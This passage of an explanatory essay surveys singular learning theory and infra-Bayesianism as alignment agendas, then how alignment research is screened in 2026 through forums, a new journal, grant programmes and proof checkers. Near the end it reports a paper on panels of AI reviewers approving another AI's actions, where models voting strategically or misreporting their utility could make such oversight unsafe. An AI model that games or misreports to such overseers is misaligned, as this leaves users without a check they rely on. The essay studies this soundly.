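where L is the lowest loss (average prediction error) the model can reach and d is its number of parameters. The lowest score wins, so extra parameters have to earn their place. The formula assumes that any change in the parameters changes the predictions. Neural networks violate this assumption, because many settings of their weights compute the same function. Sumio Watanabe showed, in work from 2001 onwards, that for such models one must replace d/2 with a number λ, the learning coefficient, which is usually smaller.

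The coefficient measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal parameter settings shrinks as the allowed loss decreases. A simple example has two parameters, u and v, each ranging from −1 to 1, and three possible loss functions, each with a minimum of zero.

| Loss | Area with loss below 0.01 | Area with loss below 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 0.39 | 0.040 | 1/2 |
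| u²v⁴ | 2.13 | 0.76 | 1/4 |

In the first row, both parameters matter, and making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the area 100-fold. In the second, only their sum matters, so the good settings form a strip along the line u + v = 0. The area shrinks about tenfold, or 100 to the power 1/2, and this exponent is λ. Counting gives λ here because one combination of parameters matters and contributes 1/2. Counting fails in the third row, where λ is 1/4, and Watanabe needed algebraic geometry to handle such cases.

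Bayesian learning can therefore favor a solution that fits worse but is simpler in this sense. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values for a small network that compresses six inputs into two dimensions. One solution arranges five of the inputs as a pentagon, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.0687. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. Ignoring smaller terms, the pentagon has the lower free energy with 100 data points (39 versus 44), while the hexagon has the lower free energy with 1,000 (107 versus 117).

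### From statistics to neural networks

Statisticians had not ignored Watanabe. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers had often used the learning coefficient, λ, and related quantities to choose between models, including in a study of how unevenly COVID-19 spreads. But mathematicians had derived exact values of λ for only a few kinds of network, so someone who trained an ordinary network could not find its λ.

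In 2022 Susan Wei, Daniel Murfet and others argued in an engineering journal that deep learning needs singular learning theory. Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, later gave up tenure to direct research at Timaeus. Timaeus is an alignment organisation that began with online seminars, a chat server and workshops. Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, who now work with Murfet, explained the theory in posts for alignment researchers, and Lau and colleagues reused a picture of theirs.

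Lau and colleagues also supplied the missing tool, a way to estimate λ near the weights that training has found:

1. Let the weights wander at random, with one pull towards low loss and another back towards the trained values.
2. Average the loss along the way and subtract the loss at the start.
3. Multiply the difference by n/log n.

One can check this by hand for the loss (u + v)². With k = n/log n, the wandering weights visit each value of u + v with frequency proportional to exp(−k(u + v)²). The average loss is therefore 1/(2k), and multiplying by k gives 1/2, as in the table.

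Lau and colleagues found the estimates accurate for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which Miki Aoyagi had worked out the true values. When they trained ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave lower estimates and better accuracy on new images. Nobody knows the true coefficients for ResNet18, so only the comparisons between runs are informative.

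The paper appeared in August 2023. According to the reference list of *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026), it was published in the proceedings of the AISTATS conference in 2025. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), which applies the measure to individual parts of a language model, was at ICLR in 2025.

### A test on a billion-parameter model

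The most informative outside test comes from Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They tested whether Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 publicly released training snapshots, could close nested brackets in the right order. By the end of training, it got 59.5% of closing brackets right. Most of its errors were new opening brackets, which are often legal too.

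Ji and colleagues first altered or removed the outputs of the model's 144 components to find which ones did the task. They then measured how steeply the model's predictions change with each component's parameters. If the geometry reflects the computation, a component's parameters should be more tightly constrained the more important it is to the task.

Changes in steepness between neighbouring snapshots tracked changes in importance to some extent, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, and a second set of inputs gave the same result. But much of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model. The steepness measure, the trace of the Fisher information matrix, is also older than singular learning theory and doesn't depend on it. A measure closer to the learning coefficient was more specific to individual components, but it did not follow the growth of a bracket-matching component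 that had already formed. The experiment is decent evidence that geometry and function are related, but weaker evidence that Watanabe's theory adds much to ordinary curvature measures.

Ji and colleagues also found that the standard estimator, at its usual settings, moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. It was therefore no longer measuring the neighbourhood of the trained model. When they strengthened the pull back to the trained values, the estimate reflected little except that pull.

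Researchers who use the theory had already admitted much of this. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) lists "several serious problems" with current practice. Theory justifies only one value of a key parameter, but that value is too small for stable estimates, and other values change the result. For Pythia models with millions to billions of parameters, the estimates were in the hundreds. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that the standard method can give plausible but inaccurate results with no indication of error. At this scale, the estimates are better read as a rough index than as Watanabe's λ. As with path analysis in sociology, people began using the method before anyone had shown that its assumptions held for their data.

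### Objections to the theory itself

Other critics accept the theorems but doubt their relevance. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise to unseen data. His example was a 15-parameter machine that fits polynomials and satisfies the theory's conditions.

Something similar happens in a smaller, invented example, where a model predicts a³x + bx⁴. If the true function is x, then a = 1 and b = 0, and λ is 1. If the true function is x⁴, then a = 0 and b = 1. The loss near that point rises only as the sixth power of a, so a contributes 1/6 to λ instead of 1/2, and λ is 2/3. So x⁴ counts as simpler than x, and the model learns it from less data, only because the designer cubed a. If the designer cubes b instead, the order reverses.

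We can therefore use the theory to work out which functions are simple for a given model. But most people who ask why deep learning works want to know why those should be the functions we meet in the world, which is a separate question. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that Skalse should have begun with this gap between what people want and what the theory currently offers, and that nothing prevents researchers from trying to close it. The results on ResNet18 suggest that real networks do favour useful functions, but they show a correlation and don't explain it.

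Another objection is that Watanabe's formula holds as the number of data points, n, grows without limit. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a forum post, argues that for networks with very many parameters, the error at realistic n could be enormous. Training also isn't Bayesian updating. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, a study of how networks memorise their training data and much later suddenly start to generalise. They used the theory to say which solution a Bayesian would prefer, and treated the time at which training switches solutions as a separate, empirical matter. In their experiments, the estimated coefficient tracked the onset of generalisation.

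### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism starts from a weakness of Bayesian learning, whose best guarantees require one of the learner's hypotheses to be exactly true. That requirement is unrealistic for an agent whose world contains other agents as complicated as itself, some of which may be predicting what it will do.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, set out an alternative on LessWrong in August 2020, beginning with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The agent rates each action by its lowest expected reward across the set, then picks the action with the highest rating.

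Suppose a light is red or green each day, and an agent may bet $1 on either colour at even odds or stay out. On even-numbered days the light is always green. On odd-numbered days a person chooses the colour in a way too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe. The hypothesis "green on even days, anything on odd days" is still true. An agent with this hypothesis bets on green on even days and stays out on odd days, because any bet then might lose. It wins an average of 50 cents a day whatever the person does.

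If the person picks green on a tenth of the odd days, a Bayesian who assumes that every day has the same chance of green does worse. She sees green 55% of the time, bets on it every day and averages 10 cents a day. A Bayesian who treats odd days separately learns to bet on red on those days and averages 90 cents, but if the person starts to anticipate her bets, she loses every odd-day bet and averages zero. The infra-Bayesian agent gives up a possible 40 cents a day in exchange for a guarantee.

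The agent must also learn which set is the right one. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe this as a game of T rounds. In each round the learner picks an action, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that action, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. If V is the best guaranteed reward per round for someone who knows the true hypothesis, the learner's regret is

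TV − (the learner's expected total reward).

Kosoy had found a learner whose regret grows only as √T for a broad class of these games. Ignoring constants, its average regret per round is about 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

Much of this was familiar under other names. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such sets of distributions credal sets, and in 1991 Peter Walley published a general theory of imprecise probability, which evaluates choices by their lowest expected value. Engineers had methods for planning against the worst case when they did not know exactly how a system behaves. According to a forum post on Kosoy's thesis, *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, Tian and colleagues had earlier proved a regret bound of this kind while studying games.

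Infra-Bayesianism adds an extra number to each distribution in the older theory, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains. When an observation rules out some possible futures, a Bayesian agent drops them, but an infra-Bayesian agent adds their value to this number. Its later choices then agree with the plan it would have made at the start, which is also the aim of updateless decision theory.

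### From the forum to learning theory

Kosoy and Appel no longer recommend their 2020 sequence as an introduction, because it "uses obsolete notation and is not optimized for pedagogy". They instead recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which builds up from standard reinforcement learning.

Infra-Bayesian researchers translated their own work for academic readers. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) went from submission to publication in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in eight months. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) appeared in the proceedings of that year's Conference on Learning Theory (pages 64 to 146). Appel and Kosoy announced the same paper on LessWrong as *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*.

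Kosoy had a technical reason to call her thesis "imprecise", since its guarantees hold for the worst hypothesis and involve no Bayesian averaging, so the change of title was not necessarily a disguise. But the conference paper also extends a theory of regret that its audience already knew, and it requires no knowledge of infra-Bayesianism. Dyson had likewise connected Feynman's diagrams to equations that physicists trusted.

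Appel and Kosoy improved the regret bound of Tian and colleagues from order T^(2/3) to order T^(1/2), where T is the number of episodes. For a million episodes, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring other factors. Like logical induction, their algorithm forms its beliefs through a prediction market and is impractical to run. Kosoy and Pathak have since found a fast learner for one special case and proved that several small generalisations of that case are NP-hard.

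### Who uses them

| | Singular learning theory | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Watanabe's papers, from 2001 | Forum sequence, 2020 |
| Peer-reviewed papers from the promoters | AISTATS and ICLR, 2025 | JMLR and COLT, 2025 |
| Outside users | Ji and colleagues, Cullen and colleagues, Graziani | Aryal and colleagues |
| What a user can measure | An estimate for any trained network | Regret in small artificial problems |
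| Software | A package, devinterp | Proof-of-concept code, 2026 |

Singular learning theory has outside users, including pure mathematicians. In *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, Graziani (2026) calculated the coefficient at an unusual kind of singular point in polynomial networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining a model's internal workings, has a section on the local learning coefficient.

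Aryal and 14 colleagues, mostly at universities, wrote the first working infra-Bayesian agent through a mentoring programme. Neither Kosoy nor Appel was among them. The agent had lower worst-case regret than standard agents in a problem where some probabilities were unknowable, and it took one box in Newcomb's problem. It handles only problems in which nothing carries over from one round to the next. They presented it at a workshop, and there seems to be no other independent implementation.

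Being able to measure something probably explains part of the difference. Someone with a trained network can download devinterp and plot the learning coefficient over training. In *From Global to Local*, one such curve for part of a small model took about 15 minutes on a specialised chip. Until 2026, a reader persuaded by infra-Bayesianism had nothing to run and could only prove more theorems. Pathfinder similarly won over sceptics of Bayesian networks by producing results on real cases. But the learning coefficient spread even though its measurements at scale were unreliable, so users may value having a number more than they should.

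Difficult mathematics is a weaker explanation. Watanabe's proofs rely on a deep theorem about singularities, and few users of the estimator have probably worked through them. They don't need to, because they can run the estimator by perturbing the weights and averaging the loss. Infra-Bayesianism had no such shortcut, and its supporters knew that it was hard to read. LessWrong's index page, *Infra-Bayesianism*, lists a 2022 job advertisement for someone to help communicate the theory. Gelb's exposition has not yet produced many new users, but it is too recent to be a fair test.

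Work from both agendas has appeared in good venues despite their low standing. Kosoy is a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, and her work passed review at a leading journal and a leading conference. We don't know how many earlier submissions failed, if any.

The two agendas also differ in age and money. Watanabe and his successors had two decades of published results before alignment researchers took an interest. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that in June 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form a larger nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution. It has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, although $52 million of that depends on hiring and computing needs. Kosoy reported in an undated appeal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, that her two-person group had spent about $400,000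 in the past year. She was trying to hire a third researcher, but the appeal raised nothing. More money buys more papers and software, but funders also favor work that is already succeeding, so the grants may partly result from uptake.

Nobody has yet shown that either theory has made a deployed AI system safer. *Patterning* (2026) uses singular learning theory to choose training data that shapes a model's internal structure, which could eventually help with safety. But Resolution's founders wrote at its launch that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory, including Timaeus, had succeeded in "affecting how deep learning works at frontier scale". Kosoy and Pathak describe their fast learner as "a small step" towards the algorithms they think alignment will require.

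## How formal alignment work is screened in 2026

Editors, funders and forum moderators can't check everything unknown authors send them. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 manuscripts arrive and 10 are valid, applicable and useful. A quick screen passes half of those 10 and 5% of the rest. That leaves about 55 to read carefully and loses five good ones.

| Screen | Wrong ones left | Right ones left | Total to read |
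|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Strict (passes 5% of wrong, 50% of right) | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Gentle (passes 15% of wrong, 90% of right) | 149 | 9 | 158 |
| Strict, after 1,000 more wrong ones arrive | 100 | 5 | 105 |

The strict screen raises the share of correct manuscripts from 1% to 9%, but half of the authors with good work never have it read. The gentle screen saves four more good manuscripts but gives reviewers 103 more to read. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for alignment research, think it reasonable to pay reviewers about $3,000 per paper. At that rate, saving each of the four would cost about $77,000.

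### Forums, a journal and a grant programme

The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, screens authors instead of manuscripts. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, newcomers have to gain "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of very good alignment work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. This rule suits a prolific amateur better than a specialist from another field who has one good theorem. The specialist can still post on LessWrong, but nobody has to read the proof. The Alignment Journal's founders say only the most popular forum work reliably gets deep expert review.

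ILIAD, a conference on mathematical alignment research, tried to provide such review. About 120 people attended the first one, in Berkeley in 2024. The organisers admit in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that they needed more than eight months to publish nine papers. They had randomly assigned each author two other submissions, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. This took little effort, but it gave up much of what a good journal offers an unknown author. The editors of the *Annals of Mathematics*, for example, kept looking until they found two specialists to review Yitang Zhang's paper.

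The organisers of the 2025 conference offered reviewers $200 for a useful report and $400 for an excellent one. First reports arrived promptly and later replies came more slowly, but the conference deadline may explain the promptness just as well as the payments do.

The Alignment Journal grew out of this experiment. Its eight senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism and the alignment work on singular learning theory, as well as professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London. Paul Christiano, who assessed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016, is an adviser. The Alignment Journal has three main criteria:

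- Correctness: proofs must be true, and serious caveats must be prominent.
- Insight: the paper must improve people's understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score is not enough.
- Value: for at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing to read now.

A submission's main claim should also still matter after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The editors reject agenda essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They also reject reports of what someone found inside a model if those reports make no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

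Some of these rules would have helped in the historical cases. The journal doesn't require strict novelty and accepts work that translates or synthesises existing ideas, so a paper like Otis Dudley Duncan's on path analysis could qualify. The editors also invite counterexamples, refutations and failed attempts at formalisation. But the value criterion disadvantages a method whose use becomes clear only decades later. The editors send papers that "could be useful to someone at some time" to preprint servers and to journals that review only for correctness.

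The first payment plan offered reviewers $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with bonuses for speed. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. For another $300, one reviewer would write a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses, relation to earlier work and likely readers. In an ordinary confidential review, most of what reviewers learn never reaches anyone else. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI relied on a favourable review that outsiders could not read, and a public summary would have let them weigh its reasons. The summaries cover only accepted papers. The plan lets rejected authors publish the review discussion, but if an author doesn't, historians will have little to study.

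On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could now submit. That day the journal's home page listed no published papers and four under review, two of which had no reviewers yet. The founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. Because the journal had not published any papers, it was too early to tell whether its paid reviewers find good work that other venues miss.

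The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) screens proposals instead of finished papers. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then studied full proposals, and the programme funded 60. The first stage therefore eliminated about seven in eight applications, and the second eliminated about two in five of those remaining. If the programme missed good ideas, it probably missed most of them at the first stage, but checking this would require rereading a sample of the rejected applications.

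Some of the winners come from outside alignment research. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. Both hold named chairs, and AISI chose their project to illustrate the range of its grants, so their award is weak evidence of how an applicant with no standing in any field would fare.

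### AI-written manuscripts

Judging papers by their appearance worked better when a professional-looking paper took months of skilled work. Thomas Royen's proof was overlooked partly because it was a Word file. Data & Society recounts a hike that Paul Ginsparg, the founder of the preprint server arXiv, took with his son, who asked a language model how to publicise a new theory of the universe. The model wrote an abstract, then a complete paper with figures and references in the typesetting system mathematicians use, and explained how to submit it to arXiv. Ginsparg had already noticed that arXiv had been rejecting a growing share of submissions since 2023.

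A researcher quoted in *Looks Like it is Happening…* kept a folder of apparently AI-made papers in one narrow specialty. During 2025 the rate rose from one a month to one a week. The explanations of why the idea was important became more coherent, but the logic would vanish "in the crucial part in the middle". This is one person's count and depends on their ability to recognise AI writing. If the pattern is general, it makes quick screening less reliable, because someone who reads only the introduction sees the best part of the paper.

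Preprint servers have responded with rules that moderators can apply quickly. arXiv said in a press release to 404 Media and other outlets that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and that computer science was the worst affected category. According to The Decoder, arXiv now takes computer science review articles and position papers only if authors show that a journal or conference has accepted them. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension. The evidence must be "incontrovertible", such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, and The Next Web adds that a section chair must confirm the penalty.

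Invented citations are becoming more common but are still rare. In a study of biomedical papers cited by The Next Web, one in 2,828 papers contained at least one fake reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. A rule based on fake references will catch the most careless authors but miss a wrong paper whose author checked the bibliography.

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, used a broader rule. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that for about three months from November 2025 it turned away papers about AI models and theories about the future of AI, but accepted some empirical social research on AI. The pause gave the moderators relief and time to write a policy. Even a correct theoretical paper on AI would have been turned away during those months.

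These decisions can affect what other venues publish. The Alignment Journal requires every submission to be on one of five preprint servers under the author's real name, so an author suspended by arXiv may have trouble submitting to the journal too. The editors make exceptions for kinds of paper that the appropriate server doesn't accept. The requirement also makes it easy for reviewers to find out who wrote a paper, and the experiments on names suggest that this will help famous authors.

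Forums check posts for signs of AI writing. LessWrong told first-time writers not to submit any AI-written text. A later LessWrong rule requires users to put AI text in labelled blocks, and software rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, even when the user is already approved. The EA Forum (2026), which serves the effective altruism movement and its many alignment researchers and funders, first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed trivial uses, while others posted AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. In July the forum began automatically labelling posts by their detector scores.

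A label is gentler than rejection because it leaves the decision to the reader, but neither rule tests whether the argument is correct. An outsider with a correct theorem but poor written English might reasonably ask a model to write it up. LessWrong's rule for first-time writers would stop that post, since most outsiders are first-time writers there.

The editors of the Alignment Journal plan to let authors use AI freely. They will look more closely at papers with high AI-detector scores, but will not reject papers because of those scores. The editors are also developing an AI tool that flags mistakes an editor can verify. If it proves accurate, the journal may automatically return flagged papers to their authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any real problems. This would make authors do more of the checking, so an inaccurate tool would waste the time of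 people whose papers were sound.

The editors also describe a much larger trial of AI reviewing, at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. All 22,977 papers that went to full review received one AI-written review, at a cost of less than $1 each. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with an especially large advantage in finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said one had changed their evaluation. At that price, checking all 1,000 manuscripts in the example for errors would cost under $1,000. These checks would not show which results matter, and AI reviewers can be biased towards well-known authors.

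A reader of the Alignment Journal's first announcement proposed that authors pay a deposit and lose it if reviewers judged their work to be junk. When one of the journal's organisers worried that research institutions would object, the reader suggested requiring deposits only from independent researchers. That would discourage junk, but only outsiders would have to risk money to submit. Another participant doubted that deposits were necessary, since the physics journal *Quantum* waives its fees for almost anyone who asks and its editors seem to have kept bad papers under control by rejecting them.

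An author's standing may matter more when manuscripts are easy to produce. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, asks whether people who lack the resources to vet new work will go back to trusting names and records. The study of internet engineers gives some reason to expect this, since they relied on names when they were short of time. But Saunders also notes that AI has made some verification easier, mostly where a machine can test a claim against something definite.

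### What a proof checker settles

A mathematical proof is the clearest case of such a claim. A proof checker, such as Lean, is software that verifies every step of a proof written in its language. In early November 2026, an AI research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory (*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, The Quantum Insider, November 2026).

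The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree d in n variables, where each variable is either 1 or −1 and the polynomial's value always lies between 0 and 1. A variable's influence measures how much the value changes, on average, when that variable flips. If the polynomial has variance ε, the conjecture states that at least one variable has an influence of roughly

(ε/d)ᶜ or more, for some fixed number c.

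This matters for quantum computers because a quantum computer that reads its input T times answers "yes" with a probability that is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can repeatedly read the most influential remaining part of the input until the rest hardly affects the answer. The conjecture implies that this takes few steps, so for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

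Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has been certified in Lean and that human experts have read and understood it. Anyone can run the checker, and its result doesn't depend on whether the author is a Nobel laureate, a retired statistician or a machine. If the three supposed proofs that Bo'az Klartag received in 2015 had been written in Lean, he could have picked out Royen's valid one without reading any of them.

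People still have to read the theorem's statement and definitions, and check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. Suppose someone writing this conjecture in Lean had typed n instead of d. The influences of all n variables add up to at least ε, so at least one of them must be at least ε/n, and the altered statement is easy to prove. Lean would accept that proof, and only a reader who knew the conjecture would notice that the proof was of the wrong theorem.

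Proof checkers could make screening much less wasteful. Suppose that 700 of the 990 wrong manuscripts contain invalid proofs, while the other 290 have valid proofs but false premises or useless results. If every author had to submit a machine-checked proof, 300 manuscripts would remain. The gentle screen would then leave about 53 to read, slightly fewer than the strict screen left before, and would keep nine of the 10 good ones. This assumes that everyone with a good manuscript can write the proof for a checker. The requirement would also catch AI-written papers whose logic breaks down in the middle. The Alignment Journal's published criteria do not include machine-checked proofs.

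The 290 valid but wrong manuscripts are a bigger problem in alignment than in pure mathematics, because alignment theorems are meant to apply to real systems. *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, a paper under review at the journal, is about when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even if no reviewer shares its user's goals. In the simplest version, each reviewer approves any proposal that raises its own utility, a number that measures how well its goals are met.

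In a small invented example, a proposal changes speed by x and safety by y, and the user's utility changes by x + y. Reviewer A's utility changes by 2x − y, and reviewer B's by 2y − x. These add up to x + y, so any proposal that benefits both reviewers also benefits the user. If one approval were enough, a proposal with x = 2 and y = −3 would pass because A gains 7, although B loses 8 and the user loses 1. By the paper's general theorem, a panel can safely tolerate k disapprovals exactly when, after any k reviewers are removed, the user's utility is still a sum of non-negative multiples of the remaining reviewers' utilities, plus a term that is never negative for any possible proposal.

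A proof checker could confirm this theorem, but not that a language model has a stable utility, that it honestly reports whether a proposal would raise that utility, or that anyone can work out the multiples. The paper considers reviewers who vote strategically, and finds that rules tolerating disapprovals can then be unsafe even when each reviewer is aligned with the user. It also reports experiments with existing models. As with Sewall Wright's guinea pigs, only such experiments can show whether the definitions fit.

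### Alignment researchers as gatekeepers

Alignment researchers now have their own funders, forums and journal, and people outside their circle accuse them, too, of ignoring outsiders. The most specific complaint concerns mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle text, are frustrated with newcomers who "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues and so often rediscover existing methods. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that some language-processing academics had nevertheless moved into the subject because students needed advisers and funders needed grant recipients.

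Economists also reinvented Philip Wright's instrumental variables. Rediscovery wastes work, and people who reinvent a method may have to relearn its limits. But it shows that they had a use for the method, so it is a milder failure than never having it. The complaint about rediscovery in interpretability also rests on the testimony of researchers who stand to get credit for the earlier methods. Counting the papers that use a known method without citing its source, both in interpretability and in other young fields, could test the complaint.

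The organisers of ILIAD write that some academics find alignment work sloppy, ignorant of earlier literature and prone to hubris, while some alignment researchers find academic work slow, incremental and too concerned with credentials. They see substantial truth in many of these criticisms. Transformer, whose main funder is also a leading funder of alignment research, warns that a small group of people who work, live and socialise together can mistake groupthink for truth.

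People who defend screening work within a closed circle first cite speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. That delay is a good reason to post results before review, but not to skip the older literature, which takes much less than three months to search, or to ignore criticism that arrives after posting.

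The other defence is to favour people one already trusts. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose members for a new team, said it was "just so much easier" to take people he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Relying on acquaintance is reasonable in hiring, which requires predicting years of work from little evidence. It is harder to justify for a finished proof, which a reader or a proof checker can examine without knowing the author.

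David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in machine-learning venues. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others said they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy. People who give the first answer assume that outsiders would have little to add, but they are badly placed to judge that, because members of a close circle may overlook the same things. If two readers each have a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw, and their chances are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If they share an assumption that hides the flaw, that figure can be as high as 20%, in which case the second reader adds nothing.

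The Alignment Journal's editors are developing a tool to find more independent reviewers. It uses language models to suggest people in neighbouring fields who have the right expertise but few citation or personal ties to alignment researchers. A bad suggestion does little harm because an editor can dismiss it.
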